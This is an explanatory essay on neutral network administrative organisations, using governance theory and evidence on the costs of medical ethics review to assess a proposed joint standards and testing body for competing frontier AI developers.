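# Neutral administrative bodies in multi-party collaborations: coordination costs, legitimacy and joint oversight among competing AI developers

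## What a network administrative organisation is

Competing companies sometimes need to work together, and they can create a separate body that sells nothing in their market and exists only to run the joint work. Researchers who study organisations call this a network administrative organisation, or NAO. For example, several makers of the same kind of product may want one test method, so that their scores are comparable, or one process for reviewing products before they go on sale. Somebody has to choose the method, keep the schedule, hold the confidential results and settle disputes. If one of the companies does this, the others have to show a rival their unreleased products and trust it not to pick a method that suits its own, and they will probably refuse. The companies can also run the work jointly through meetings, but the meetings take time from everyone's main job.

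The companies that build the most capable AI systems now have this problem. In September 2026 OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google, two of its main competitors, on a common standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The theory of NAOs developed earlier, around hospitals, welfare agencies and small manufacturers, but its vocabulary applies reasonably well to AI.

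### The basic terms

*Modes of Network Governance* (Provan and Kenis, 2008) defines a network narrowly, as three or more legally independent organisations that work towards a collective goal as well as their own. This excludes joint ventures and alliances in which firms hold shares. It also excludes ties that form without anyone planning them, such as those between AI companies whose researchers change employers and read each other's papers. A network in this sense has no owner and no legal existence of its own, and its members follow its rules voluntarily.

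A network without a boss can still have unequal members. Van den Oord (2023) points out in *The Governance of Organizational Networks* that members of such a network get their way through expertise, reputation, or control of something the others need. Among AI developers, this could be the strongest model, since a comparison of models that leaves out the best one is not very useful.

The usual academic definition of "collaborative governance" is narrower than the phrase suggests. In *Collaborative Governance in Theory and Practice*, Ansell and Gash reserve the term for a formal forum that a public agency starts and that aims for consensus on public policy or public management. People from outside government must take a direct part in its decisions, not merely be consulted. A body that three AI companies set up among themselves therefore falls outside the definition, while a government forum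 where developers and civil society groups decide on testing rules could fall inside it. This matters when someone cites research on collaborative governance in support of a private body, because all 137 cases behind Ansell and Gash's model involved a public agency.

Transaction costs are the costs of finding partners, agreeing terms, monitoring and enforcing, as distinct from the cost of the work itself. Suppose two developers want to run the same test for dangerous biological knowledge on their models. The cost of the work is the computing time and the experts who grade the answers. The transaction costs are the lawyers who draft the confidentiality agreement, the weeks of argument over settings, and the effort of checking that the other side ran the agreed version. Van den Oord credits the economics of transaction costs with the idea that networks exist because they can sometimes handle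 dealings between organisations more cheaply than a market or a single merged company could. Coordination costs are the transaction costs of acting jointly plus the cost of whatever body or meetings do the coordinating. An NAO adds salaries and an office, so it has to save more than these cost to be worthwhile.

Legitimacy means acceptance, and a network needs it from both members and outsiders. A network has internal legitimacy when its members regard it and its rules as a proper and useful way to act. This is hard for rivals, who are used to treating each other as opponents, and Provan and Kenis warn that a network without internal legitimacy is likely to exist in name only. A network has external legitimacy when governments, customers, the public and companies that stayed out accept it too. It can have one kind without the other, since developers might be content with a review process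 that independent researchers regard as a sham.

Two further terms describe the members' relations with each other. Goal consensus is how far they agree on what the network is for and how it should work. Trust density is the share of member pairs that trust each other. Five companies make ten pairs. If the only trust is between one well-regarded company and each of the other four, the density is 4/10, or 0.4, and every trusting pair includes that company. A network with the same density but with trust spread across the group would need to be governed differently, so Provan and Kenis consider how centralised trust is as well as how dense. They also separate trust from goal consensus, because trust comes from reputation and past dealings. Two AI developers can agree completely that dangerous models need to be detected and still not want to share their unreleased models with each other.

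### Two questions and three forms

According to Provan and Kenis, researchers before 2008 had mostly treated networks as a single type, a general alternative to markets and hierarchies. Provan and Kenis sorted networks by who governs them. They asked whether governance is brokered, meaning that decisions about the whole network pass through one organisation, and if so, whether that organisation is a member or an outsider.

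In shared governance, the members run the network together, without a broker. For example, a handful of investment banks and venture capital firms might jointly fund one project. They may differ a lot in size, but each has a roughly equal say in joint decisions, and none speaks for the whole group. A few members may handle the paperwork.

Provan and Kenis call the broker a lead organisation when it is itself a member of the network. In film production, for example, a major studio is often at the centre of a set of independent companies, and all the key decisions go through it. A lead organisation may cover the network's administrative costs itself, and the network's goals may be close to its own. This is convenient for the leader but gives the other members reason to be wary.

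A network administrative organisation (NAO) is a broker from outside the network that exists only to govern it. Provan and his colleague Sherrie Human had earlier studied two networks of American wood-products firms. Every member firm was for-profit, and each network had a non-profit body that ran it and made no wood products.

The two questions have four possible combinations of answers, but a network with no broker cannot have an outside broker, so three forms remain. In practice, networks may mix these forms. One organisation may handle a few central tasks and leave the rest to the members, or subgroups may divide the tasks. The forms describe only how a network is governed. Under an NAO, members still deal with each other directly, so a developer that finds a security flaw can call a competitor about it.

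An NAO is an "outsider" in that it is not in the members' line of business, but the members still control it. Van den Oord describes shared governance and lead-organisation governance as having one tier, because the organisations that manage the network also supervise it. An NAO adds a tier, because its staff manage the network from day to day while the members supervise the staff. Anyone judging a proposal for a "separate" body should therefore ask how much control the members would keep over it.

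The classification is useful for sorting proposals but less useful for predicting which of them will work. In a theoretical article, Provan and Kenis inferred from earlier studies and their own observation that each form suits different levels of trust, size, agreement and skill. Van den Oord went through 803 articles that cited theirs and kept 121 for review. He and his co-authors, including Kenis, concluded that researchers had adopted the vocabulary but still lacked evidence on which form is effective under which conditions.

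### What an NAO can look like

An NAO can be as small as one person, whom the literature calls a facilitator or broker, or as large as a staffed organisation with its own premises, an executive director and a board. Provan and Kenis associate the larger kind with networks that face unusual or complicated problems or need legitimacy with outsiders, and both conditions seem to apply to AI testing. The board, usually made up of all or some of the network's members, decides strategy and leaves operations to the director.

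An NAO can be a government body, a non-profit or a for-profit corporation. Provan and Kenis give the accounting network Nexia International as an example of the for-profit form. Members can create an NAO themselves, or a government or funder can make it a condition of the network's existence. Governments tend to set up their NAOs at the start and use money to get the network going. Other NAOs mostly appear once a network has begun to mature.

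Proposals for AI already differ in these ways. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a body funded by the developers and backed by the US government. Its board would have an independent majority and include technical experts and people from industry, government and the open-source community, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. The board of a textbook NAO, by contrast, is made up of its members. The Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been planning since then, would start without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

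Three other kinds of organisation do similar work, and public debate often runs them together with NAOs.

- A regulator gets its authority from law and can punish a company that never agreed to its rules. Australia announced plans for one in November 2026. As Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) explains, it would enforce duties on every frontier AI company that wishes to operate in the country, including independent evaluation and rapid reporting of incidents, with "significant penalties" for breaches. An NAO has only the powers that its members, or whoever mandated the network, have given it.
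- A trade association speaks for its members' interests, above all to government. An NAO may lobby too (Provan and Kenis list this among its possible outside tasks), but lobbying is a sideline to running the joint work. If it becomes the main activity, the body has turned into a trade association whatever its charter calls it.
- A testing company examines products, usually under a contract with their maker. It does not decide what the group of makers should do together. An NAO might hire several such companies and hold them all to one method.

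Real bodies mix these roles. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), on which Hassabis modelled his proposal, polices Wall Street. It is private and funded by the industry, but works under US government oversight. It is a self-regulatory organisation, meaning a private body that makes and enforces rules for its own industry, sometimes under a public regulator. In September 2026, 李 reported in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that the planners of the Standards Authority for Frontier AI had not decided whether it should test models itself or leave that to a centre in the US Commerce Department. A body that writes the test, runs it and certifies the auditors could repeat the same mistake in all three roles.

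### What "neutral" means

An NAO is neutral when it has no product that competes with its members' products and does not depend on any one member. It can still have firm opinions, since a reviewer can conclude that a company's model is unsafe without taking a competitor's side.

A body usually either has a competing product or doesn't, but its financial dependence on a member is a matter of degree. Suppose an NAO has a budget of $12 million a year. If six members pay $2 million each, losing any one of them would strain the body but not close it. If one member pays $8 million, its departure would close the office, and the staff will know this when they write up that member's results.

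For a body that examines AI models, dependence on developers for access may matter more than dependence on them for money, because the body can see only what they let it see. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that staff from four outside organisations would work as "embedded assessors" of its safety practices. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts the assessors, they must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to others, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.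 It may well do so, but for now the assessors are more independent than OpenAI's own staff and less independent than people who could choose for themselves whom to question.

Governments can create dependence too. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) argued for independent standard-setting and auditing, and against a regulator under White House control. TechCentral reports that critics had a similar worry about Hassabis's proposal, which they said might leave Washington in control.

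Neutrality between members also does not protect an NAO from capture, which is the control of a rule-making body by those it is meant to oversee. Members can capture it together, without any one of them being dominant. For example, six developers who fund an NAO in equal shares may all prefer an easy test. If the NAO adopted one, it would treat all six fairly but fail everyone else.

### The developers and the three jobs

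A frontier developer is a company that builds AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. There is no agreed threshold for that level. The Australian government refers to "the most sophisticated models at the cutting edge of current technological capability", which does not specify one. One practical list is the signers of a voluntary safety accord with the White House, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* names as SpaceX (the home of Elon Musk's xAI), Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. The list includes Nvidia, whose main business is selling chips, but omits the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Zhipu AI, which TechCentral describes as closing in on the frontier. The planners of the Standards Authority for Frontier AI expected to leave Meta out of the first round of assessments, according to 李. Depending on the definition,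 the network might have three members, six, or eight or more, so whoever sets the definition has considerable influence over which companies must follow the rules.

These companies might give a joint body three jobs. The least intrusive is writing shared standards, which could define what counts as a safety incident and how soon a developer must report it. A developer can follow such standards without showing anyone its model.

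In a joint test, several developers' models go through one agreed method. The method must specify both the questions and the test harness (the software, tools and settings through which the tester runs the model), because a different harness can change the score. The White House signatories have agreed to hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by the end of 2026. If each company picks its own auditor and each auditor picks its own harness, nobody will be able to compare the six reports.

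The third job is pre-deployment review, in which someone other than the developer examines a model before the company releases it or uses it widely internally. Hassabis proposed that developers share models up to 30 days before release. This would be voluntary at first, but passing the review would become a condition of entering the US market if the assessments prove reliable. The reviewer would learn what a company is about to launch and when, and could delay the launch if the review were compulsory. Of the three jobs, developers would be least willing to give this one to a competitor.

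## When a separate body saves more than it costs

Economists usually start their analysis of joint action by imagining that it costs nothing to arrange. In 1960 Ronald Coase argued that if people whose activities harm each other have clear legal rights and can bargain for free, they will reach a deal that nobody could improve on without making someone else worse off. Feiock's *Institutional Collective Action and Local Governance* applies this argument to neighbouring American cities. When one city's policy harms its neighbour, the two can negotiate compensation without merging into a single government. By the same logic, AI developers who could bargain for free would not need an NAO. Six of them could agree on a test for dangerous capabilities and check that everyone had run it.

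Real bargaining takes time and lawyers, so some deals that would benefit everyone never happen. Oliver Williamson, who developed Coase's idea into a theory of how organisations arrange their dealings, emphasised asset specificity. An asset is specific to a deal if it is durable and has little use outside that deal. Feiock's example is a shared landfill. The city that builds it must make it larger than it needs for itself, and pays for the extra space if the others pull out. The others could lose their share of the space if the owner wants it back as the city grows. Similarly, a developer might spend months connecting its systems to one evaluator's secure testing equipment, and the evaluator could then raise its price. Parties who foresee this will ask for elaborate contracts or stay away. If a joint body owns the equipment, no single evaluator can exploit the developers' investment in this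 way, though the developers still lose that investment if the body fails.

Feiock divides the costs of joint action into information, negotiation, enforcement and agency costs. Enforcement costs include monitoring, and agency costs arise when negotiators' aims don't fully match those of the people they represent. For a joint testing programme, it helps to treat monitoring and enforcement separately, because a central body is likely to be much better at monitoring than at enforcement.

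### What a central body makes cheaper

Search costs are the costs of finding a partner and learning what it has to offer. For *Do Networks Solve Collective Action Problems?*, Scholz, Berardo and Kile surveyed 508 people involved in managing 22 American estuaries, where towns, water agencies and conservation groups often hinder each other's work. Organisations that sat between contacts who would otherwise not communicate collaborated more than those whose contacts all knew each other, even though cheating is harder to hide in a close-knit group. The researchers concluded that finding opportunities was a bigger obstacle than trusting partners, although an organisation may also become central because it collaborates so much.

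This supports a hub, but less strongly for AI than for estuaries, because frontier developers are few and already know who the others are. They may know less about which outside evaluators can competently test, for example, whether a model would help with cyberattacks. A body that kept a vetted list of evaluators would save each developer the search.

A central body has its clearest advantage in reducing bargaining, because it can offer everyone the same contract. In American medical research, for example, when several hospitals take part in one trial, each hospital's ethics committee, or institutional review board (IRB), has traditionally reviewed it separately. Hospitals can agree to rely on one board instead, but they used to do this through many agreements with different terms. Each agreement needed legal review and approval at every institution, according to *The SMART IRB platform*.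 In 2016 a federally funded project called SMART IRB launched a single agreement that an institution can join once. *Resources to assist in the transition to a single IRB model* explains that a hospital that joins can use several outside boards without negotiating with each of them. *Implementation of single IRB review for multisite human subjects research* (Green, Goodman and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 1,080 organisations had signed by March 2023.

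Standard terms also prevent quarrels about who got the better deal. Feiock cites experiments in which people turned down offers that would have benefited them because the stronger side stood to gain disproportionately. The organisers of Beat AML, a leukaemia trial with several drug companies, set standard contract and budget terms from the start. *Streamlined Operational Approaches and Use of e-Technologies in Clinical Trials* explains that the aim was to put all the hospitals and companies on a level footing, without local incentives that might distort the programme. A small AI developer might likewise be reassured to know that Google has to sign the same testing agreement.

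Monitoring costs depend on how easily people can measure what they agreed on. Feiock expects cities to cooperate more readily on water or refuse collection than on policing, whose results are harder to measure. The safety of an AI model is closer to policing in this respect, so monitoring it takes expertise, and a body that serves several developers can spread the cost of that expertise among them. Relias Media's *Research tries to get a handle on IRB costs and variability* describes a 2004 study of 81 ethics boards at veterans' hospitals and their affiliates. Boards that handled up to 151 reviews and other actions a year spent $2,781 on each. Medium-sized boards, which handled up to 826, spent $416, or 85% less. The comparison doesn't account for quality, so some of the difference could be due to more cursory work at the medium-sized boards. A central AI reviewer would also have few cases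 at first. If six developers each released four major models a year, it would have 24, though each would be far larger than a typical ethics application.

Enforcement is harder to centralise. In a close group, members can see who has broken a promise and refuse to work with them again. Feiock warns that a hub may lower information costs but raise bargaining and enforcement costs, because whoever runs it can withhold or slant information. Kaul and Luo, in *The Comparative Governance of Collective Action*, argue on theoretical grounds that the state has the lowest enforcement costs and non-profits have the lowest costs of probity (roughly, of keeping the organisation honest). If they're right, a private non-profit NAO would be better at producing a believable test result than at making a developer act on it.

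Permanent staff can still reduce the number of disputes by remembering how members settled earlier ones. Suppose two developers disagree about whether a test allows the model to search the web. If the staff ruled on this last year, they can apply the ruling again, whereas the developers' own negotiators may have changed jobs. Experience can also improve the procedures. StrokeNet, an American network for stroke trials, has used one central ethics board since its first study in 2014. Linke, Braggs-Brown and colleagues (2026) report in *Ten years of Central IRB review for an NIH-funded large clinical trial* that the board approved 16 more studies over the following decade, during which the university office behind it refined its review process.

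### Counting the agreements

The usual argument for a hub is that it needs fewer links. Connecting every pair of n members takes n(n − 1)/2 links, while a hub needs only n, one to each member. The number of pairs grows with the square of n. Provan and Kenis write that the number of potential relationships grows "exponentially" with the number of organisations. This is true if relationships include groups of any size, because n members can form 2ⁿ − n − 1 groups of two or more.

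| Members | Pairs | Links to a hub | Possible groups of two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 6 | 15 | 6 | 57 |
| 10 | 45 | 10 | 1,013 |
| 20 | 190 | 20 | 1,048,555 |

Scholz and his co-authors also use "exponentially" loosely. In their own example, a group of four needs only four new links to admit a fifth member. The distinction matters for small networks because exponential growth would make a central body look indispensable almost immediately, but with three developers a hub saves no links. Counting groups would be right only if every possible subset of developers wanted its own agreement, which seems unlikely.

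For joint testing, the more relevant links are between developers and evaluators. If each of n developers signs a contract with each of E evaluators, they need nE agreements. If everyone signs with a central body instead, they need n + E. In an illustrative case, each bilateral agreement costs $150,000, for lawyers and for staff time spent on confidentiality, access and settings, while each agreement with the central body costs $100,000 because the terms are standard. Six developers and five evaluators then need 30 bilateral agreements, costing $4.5 million, or 11 agreements with the central body, costing $1.1 million. On this count, the body pays for itself only if it costs less than $3.4 million a year. With three developers and two evaluators, six bilateral agreements cost $0.9 million and five agreements with the central body cost $0.5 million. The $0.4 million difference might pay for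 two experienced employees.

Even the larger margin rests on generous assumptions. The most important are these:

- Every developer uses every evaluator. If each of the six uses only two, they need 12 bilateral agreements, which cost $1.8 million, and the margin falls to $0.7 million.
- The parties renegotiate every year. If an agreement lasts three years, the saving of $3.4 million is worth about $1.1 million a year.
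- The alternative to a hub is a fresh negotiation each time. Developers could instead adopt a common template, as the hospitals did, and continue to sign bilateral contracts. If the template cut the price of each contract to $50,000, all 30 would cost $1.5 million, and the hub would save only $0.4 million more.

I think the third is the most likely to be overlooked in proposals. Much of the apparent saving from a new institution may really come from a good standard contract, which somebody has to draft and update but which doesn't need a board or a chief executive.

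The case for a body is stronger if it also spares developers from duplicating tests. Suppose each of the six now spends $500,000 a year building and maintaining its own test for dangerous biological knowledge, or $3 million in total. A shared test might cost $800,000, since its harness has to work with six companies' models. This saves $2.2 million and raises the break-even cost from $3.4 million to $5.6 million a year. For three developers, the same test saves $0.7 million and brings the break-even cost to $1.1 million. These savings exclude the computing time and expert graders needed to run the test on each model, which developers must pay for either way. Each additional shared test adds to the total. American chipmakers sought similar savings when they pooled research in a consortium called SEMATECH.

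Some duplication is worth keeping, however. *The Cost of Institutional Review Board Procedures in Multicenter Observational Research* describes a study of ordinary medical care at nine sites, in which researchers and ethics boards exchanged over 15,000 pages without substantially changing the study's essential procedures. The study carried minimal risk, so a second reviewer had little to find. By contrast, two teams that test a powerful AI model with different harnesses may well get different answers, and the disagreement would be informative. A fair calculation would therefore count eliminating a repeated test as a saving only if the test was unlikely to reveal anything new.

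### What the body adds to the bill

Members have to supervise an NAO as well as pay for it, because its staff may develop aims of their own, such as expanding the organisation or avoiding difficult work. To continue the illustration, if each of the six developers spends $200,000 a year on a board representative and the staff who brief them, supervision costs $1.2 million, and the NAO saves money only if its own budget is below $4.4 million. With three developers, supervision costs $0.6 million and the budget has to be below $0.5 million.

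Feiock calls situations like this institutional collective action dilemmas, in which organisations that decide separately end up with a worse result than they could have reached together. *Regional Governance and Institutional Collective Action for Environmental Sustainability in China* (Feiock, 2016) distinguishes two costs of escaping them. Decision costs rise with the number of parties that must agree, and autonomy costs rise with the authority of the arrangement, from informal understandings through contracts to rules imposed by a higher authority. *The Institutional Collective Action Framework* (Feiock, 2013) expects organisations to favour the arrangement that offers the most gain for the least cost, given the risk that cooperation will fail. On this view, developers can be expected to accept shared standards before they accept pre-deployment review.

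Autonomy costs can easily exceed everything calculated so far. If a new model would bring in $5 million a day, a review that delays it by a week postpones $35 million of revenue, about ten times the illustrative saving on contracts. Legal fees matter little to a large developer, whose willingness to join will probably depend far more on the body's speed than on its budget.

A new body also adds procedure. Since 2018 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American medical research, has required a single ethics board for most of the multi-site studies it pays for, and a wider federal rule followed. In 2022 the team behind SMART IRB invited 63 people from hospitals, universities, funders and regulators to discuss why the requirement was still causing problems. Green and colleagues report that most hospitals still reviewed studies that an outside board had already approved,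 some in nearly as much detail as before. Hospitals did this because they remain responsible for research on their premises and need to know whether their staff and equipment are adequate. The lead research team had also become a go-between for the central board and all the other sites, often without the money or training for it. For simple, low-risk studies, which most hospitals had approved in under two weeks, the invitees thought the new arrangement often took more effort than separate reviews.

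These are the impressions of people who work in the system and were selected by the organisers, but the mechanism applies fairly directly to AI. A developer will remain responsible for its model after a joint body examines it, so it will want to continue its own safety review. If a government centre also tests the model, the joint review becomes a third one. A proposal that counts each company's existing review as a saving probably overestimates the savings.

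*Economic analysis of a single institutional review board data exchange standard* (2022) estimated the time and cost of some of the remaining work. Adding one site to a study under a single board took 15.5 hours, or $1,609. Continuing review took 36.5 hours per site per year, or $4,110, so a study with 20 sites would spend about $82,000 a year on it. A common data format would save 2.5 hours when adding a site and 9 hours per site per year on continuing review. Signed agreements don't remove the need for this work, and *The IRB Reliance Exchange (IREx)* describes them as necessary but not sufficient. An AI testing body would likewise need shared forms and software as well as contracts.

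### A central board with its accounts open

The most direct comparison of a central body's costs with its savings comes from the US National Cancer Institute (NCI), which created a central ethics board for large cancer trials in 2001. A hospital that joined no longer had to hold its own full review, because the chair of its local board or a deputy could accept the central board's decision. In *Costs and Benefits of the National Cancer Institute Central Institutional Review Board*, Wagner, Murray and colleagues (2009) compared hospitals that used the board with hospitals that did not. They asked research staff and local boards how long they had spent on the most recently approved trial, and converted the hours into money at national average wages.

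*Central Institutional Review Board (CIRB)* (Mooney, Goldberg and Wagner, 2009), a presentation to the institute's advisers, reports that hospitals using the board saved $717 on each initial review, $321 in research staff time and $396 in local board staff time. Local approval also came 34 days sooner. Hospitals saved no significant amount on amendments or continuing reviews. The central board handled about 148 initial reviews a month, which saved its member hospitals roughly $106,000. It cost about $160,000 a month to run, so the net loss was about $55,000 a month.

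At $717 a review, the board would have needed about 223 reviews a month to break even, about 50% more than it had, assuming its own costs stayed the same. The presentation doesn't give this figure, but it notes that savings would rise if more hospitals joined and if members used the board as intended. The calculation leaves out the value of faster and more predictable reviews. NIH's *Centralized Review Process Markedly Expedites Approval of Cancer Clinical Trials* (2009) mentions another omission, the benefit of getting new cancer treatments to patients sooner. That benefit could be much larger than $55,000 a month, but nobody measured it.

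The estimates are rough because they rely on the memory of the 60% of research staff (300 of 498) and 42% of local boards (50 of 120) that replied. Hospitals chose whether to join, so those that did may have been more efficient to begin with. The institute also funded the evaluation of its own board, although the result was presumably not the one it would have wanted.

The institute paid the running costs while the hospitals kept the savings, so each hospital had a reason to join even though the system as a whole lost money. An AI testing body funded by a government grant or a philanthropic donor could attract members in the same way, in which case its popularity would be weak evidence that it saves more than it costs.

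The central board was also slow at first, taking a median of 157 days to approve a trial in 2007 and 95.5 days in 2008. The 34 days were saved at the local stage, after the central board's review. In May 2009 the institute began to run the board's review alongside its own, with agreed deadlines and the trial's leaders available to answer questions. The first nine trials under this procedure took a median of 45 days. The sample is small, but the fall from 157 days to 45 suggests that the order of the steps affected how long central review took at least as much as the decision to centralise did. Even the fastest of the nine took 31 days, one day longer than the review period Hassabis proposed for AI models.

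### How little researchers have measured

Outside medicine, research on collaboration seldom measures the time and money spent on coordination. Several well-designed studies concern the National Estuary Program, through which the US government supports joint planning in coastal watersheds. *Building Consensual Institutions* (Schneider, Scholz and colleagues, 2003) compared networks in estuaries inside the programme with networks in similar estuaries outside it. *Collaborative Environmental Institutions* (Lubell, 2004) made the same kind of comparison for consensus and cooperation, using survey data from more than 800 respondents. These comparisons can help show whether a programme brings people together, but not whether the result justified the meetings, because the outcomes they measure are relationships and attitudes rather than hours or dollars.

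Mewhirter, Lubell and colleagues (2017), in *Transaction Costs and the Perceived Effectiveness of Complex Institutional Systems*, come closer to the question. They surveyed participants in water management in Tampa Bay, the California Delta and Argentina's Paraná delta. They inferred transaction costs from likely sources, such as conflict and poor knowledge of the other participants, and examined how these related to participants' ratings of the forums they attended. The importance of each source varied by place. The researchers advise new systems to meet often at first, so that participants learn what the others want, and older systems to invest more in scientific knowledge. An AI body would be new, so this is a reason to expect it to need frequent meetings in its first years. But participants' ratings don't show whether a forum was worth the time they spent in it.

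Even for ethics review, where complaints about cost are common, Silberman and Kahn's *Burdens on research imposed by institutional review boards* found too little evidence for a valid estimate of the burden. The one exception was studies reviewed by several local boards, and even there it concluded only that the burden was likely to be real. AI developers could avoid some of this uncertainty by recording the hours and legal fees that each evaluation agreement requires before they set up a joint body. Otherwise, they will have to reconstruct those figures from memory, as the cancer hospitals did, when somebody asks whether the body is worth its budget.

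## Choosing who should run the collaboration

Even where a separate body would save money, members can run the work themselves or let one of them lead. Provan and Kenis observe that people who set up networks often copy a form they have seen elsewhere, or follow experience or personal preference. They argue that a form chosen this way is unlikely to work unless it also suits the network. The four conditions they say to check are how trust is distributed, how many members there are, how far the members agree on goals, and how much the network needs skills of its own. On the number of members, for instance, FINRA, which Hassabis uses as a model, oversees far more firms than there are frontier developers.

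They generally expect a broker to do better than shared governance as trust becomes sparser, membership grows, agreement weakens and the need for skills increases. The choice between the two kinds of broker is less intuitive, because they expect a lead organisation to cope with less trust and less agreement than an NAO can.

### The four conditions

Shared governance needs trust between most pairs of members, though not deep trust, since they have nobody else to rely on. A lead organisation needs much less because it deals with each member separately, so every member has to trust the leader but not necessarily the others. An NAO falls in between, because its members have to supervise the staff together, which is difficult if they suspect each other's motives. When one member complains that the director is biased, for example, the others will wonder whether it just wants a better test score.

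This complicates the usual argument that rivals need a neutral body because they distrust each other. By Provan and Kenis's reasoning, rivals with almost no mutual trust would struggle to supervise a neutral body, and would do better to follow a member they all trust, if there is one. But this reasoning assumes that the members do the supervising. A board with an independent majority, as in Hassabis's proposal, would take over much of that work, although the members would then have to trust the independent directors.

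Size matters because a small group can meet in person when something goes wrong. With 10 or 20 organisations, members of a shared-governance network tend either to neglect important matters or to spend a lot of time coordinating, and distance makes this worse. Provan and Kenis borrow a rule of thumb from research on small groups that shared governance is most likely to work with fewer than six to eight organisations. They add that no number is correct for every network, and that a network whose members widely trust one another should be able to handle more. They expect an NAO to cope best with the largest networks because it has its own administrative structure.

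A Dutch case in van den Oord's thesis shows the danger of having many organisations and no coordinator. Twenty-seven organisations were involved in the care of one family in 2002. People close to one of the children reported abuse three times, but inspectors later found no sign that any professional had followed up. The child died in 2013, after her stepfather tortured her. The inspectors noted that nobody had coordinated the services or taken responsibility for the children's interests. The case strongly supports having a coordinator, but it doesn't show which kind would have been best.

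Goal consensus matters because members who run a network together have nobody to settle their disagreements. A lead organisation can work with moderately low consensus, since it makes most of the decisions itself. Provan and Kenis think such a network can hold together in the short run, but doubt that it will last. An NAO needs moderately high consensus. At least some members, often those on its board, have to be committed to the joint goals, while its staff deal with conflicts and try to win over the rest. Members may well agree that the NAO is valuable and still disagree about what it should do. If they agree on almost nothing, there may be little point in having a network.

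Agreeing on a joint goal is different from having similar goals. Two companies that both want to sell the best AI model have similar goals, which may make them reluctant to share information.

A network may need network-level competencies, meaning skills for the group as a whole, because of its work or because of outside pressure. If members depend heavily on each other's contributions, somebody has to monitor quality and resolve disputes, and the members may not know how. Outside pressure can come from a new regulation or a funder with many demands. Under shared governance, all the members share the work of responding to a funder, whereas an NAO gives the funder a single point of contact. A lead organisation can also be that contact, but it may lack the skills the group needs and may not want to pay for them. An NAO's staff are employed to develop those skills, although a small budget can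 prevent them from doing so.

Provan and Kenis summarise their predictions as follows:

| Form | Trust | Members | Goal consensus | Need for network-level competencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared governance | High density | Few | High | Low |
| Lead organisation | Low density, highly centralised | Moderate number | Moderately low | Moderate |
| NAO | Moderate density, with members monitoring the NAO | Moderate to many | Moderately high | High |

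The three rows correspond to their propositions 2, 3 and 4. Each form will be most effective when all four conditions are at the levels in its row. (Proposition 4 is slightly broader than the table, since it covers NAOs where trust is "moderately to widely shared".) Under proposition 1, a form is less likely to work the more conditions differ from those it needs, and the further they differ. A badly matched network will achieve little, dissolve or change its form.

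The theory has no rule for weighing the conditions against each other. For example, Proposition 1 doesn't settle how to govern a network with few members and a great need for skills, because its size favors shared governance and its need for skills favors an NAO. The theory also leaves "moderate" undefined, except for the rule of thumb about size. This makes it hard to refute, because someone who wants to defend a failed prediction can usually claim that trust was a little lower than it seemed.

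### How hard the choice is to reverse

Apart from tensions over efficiency and legitimacy, every network has to balance flexibility against stability. It has to respond quickly when circumstances change, but members and outsiders also need to know what to expect from it. According to proposition 7, shared governance favours flexibility, while lead organisations and NAOs favour stability. Under shared governance, the people who notice that a rule has stopped working can change it themselves. An NAO's formal procedures and permanent structure help it give consistent answers but slow it down. Provan and Kenis think that a network can achieve both flexibility and stability if it reviews its structure often and accepts disruptive changes.

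A test that is informative for this year's AI models may be too easy for next year's, so the method has to change often. But if it changes too much, nobody can tell whether a new model is more dangerous than the last one.

Proposition 8, the last, concerns how networks change their form. Provan and Kenis expect a successful shared-governance network to attract members and then need a broker, because it is larger and trust is more diffuse. It can move to a lead organisation or an NAO. A network with a lead organisation is more likely to move to an NAO than back to shared governance, partly because growth in membership is difficult to reverse. An NAO is the least likely of the three forms to change, because it is the most formal. These changes happen only if members decide to hand control to a third party.

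If this is right, founders who are unsure should lean towards shared governance, because they can replace it later. An NAO is harder to undo, since it will have employees, an office and perhaps a government that relies on it. However, waiting also has risks, because a lead organisation that enjoys running things may refuse to hand over control.

### What the tests found

The best-known empirical study in this field predates the theory. *A Preliminary Theory of Interorganizational Network Effectiveness* (Provan and Milward, 1995) compared the mental health systems of four American cities using surveys, interviews, documents and observations. It assessed effectiveness with outcome data from samples of clients, their families and their case managers. The main findings were that networks did better with centralised integration, plentiful resources, external control and stability. Stability seemed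 to help even where resources were inadequate.

The study had only four cases and at least four possible explanations, so it couldn't isolate the effect of any one factor. Its results also depend on who judges effectiveness. In *Towards an exogenous theory of public network performance*, Kenis and Provan (2009) point out that the four networks' effectiveness differed depending on whether clients, families or case managers assessed it. They argue that choosing a criterion is a value judgement that data can't settle. Similarly, developers might call an AI testing body effective if it is fast, while a government might care only about how many dangerous models it catches.

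Lead organisations and NAOs both centralise a network, so the finding on centralised integration gives some support to having a broker but doesn't help with choosing between the two.

*Heading towards a Network Theory of Effectiveness*, a talk by Jörg Raab, describes how researchers later tried to repeat the result by adding four similar networks in the Netherlands and analysing all eight together. They used qualitative comparative analysis (QCA), a method for finding combinations of conditions that occur with an outcome instead of estimating each condition's separate effect. They confirmed the main findings from 1995 and identified two combinations that led to effective networks.

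Raab, Mannak and Cambré then applied the method to 39 Dutch crime-prevention networks known as Safety Houses, in *Combining structure, governance, and context* (2015). They studied ten in depth, with documents, interviews, observations and a survey of participants, and interviewed the managers of the other 29. They used "crisp-set" QCA, in which each condition is either present or absent. The effective networks fitted this formula:

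central integration AND at least three years old AND high stability AND (considerable resources OR an NAO)

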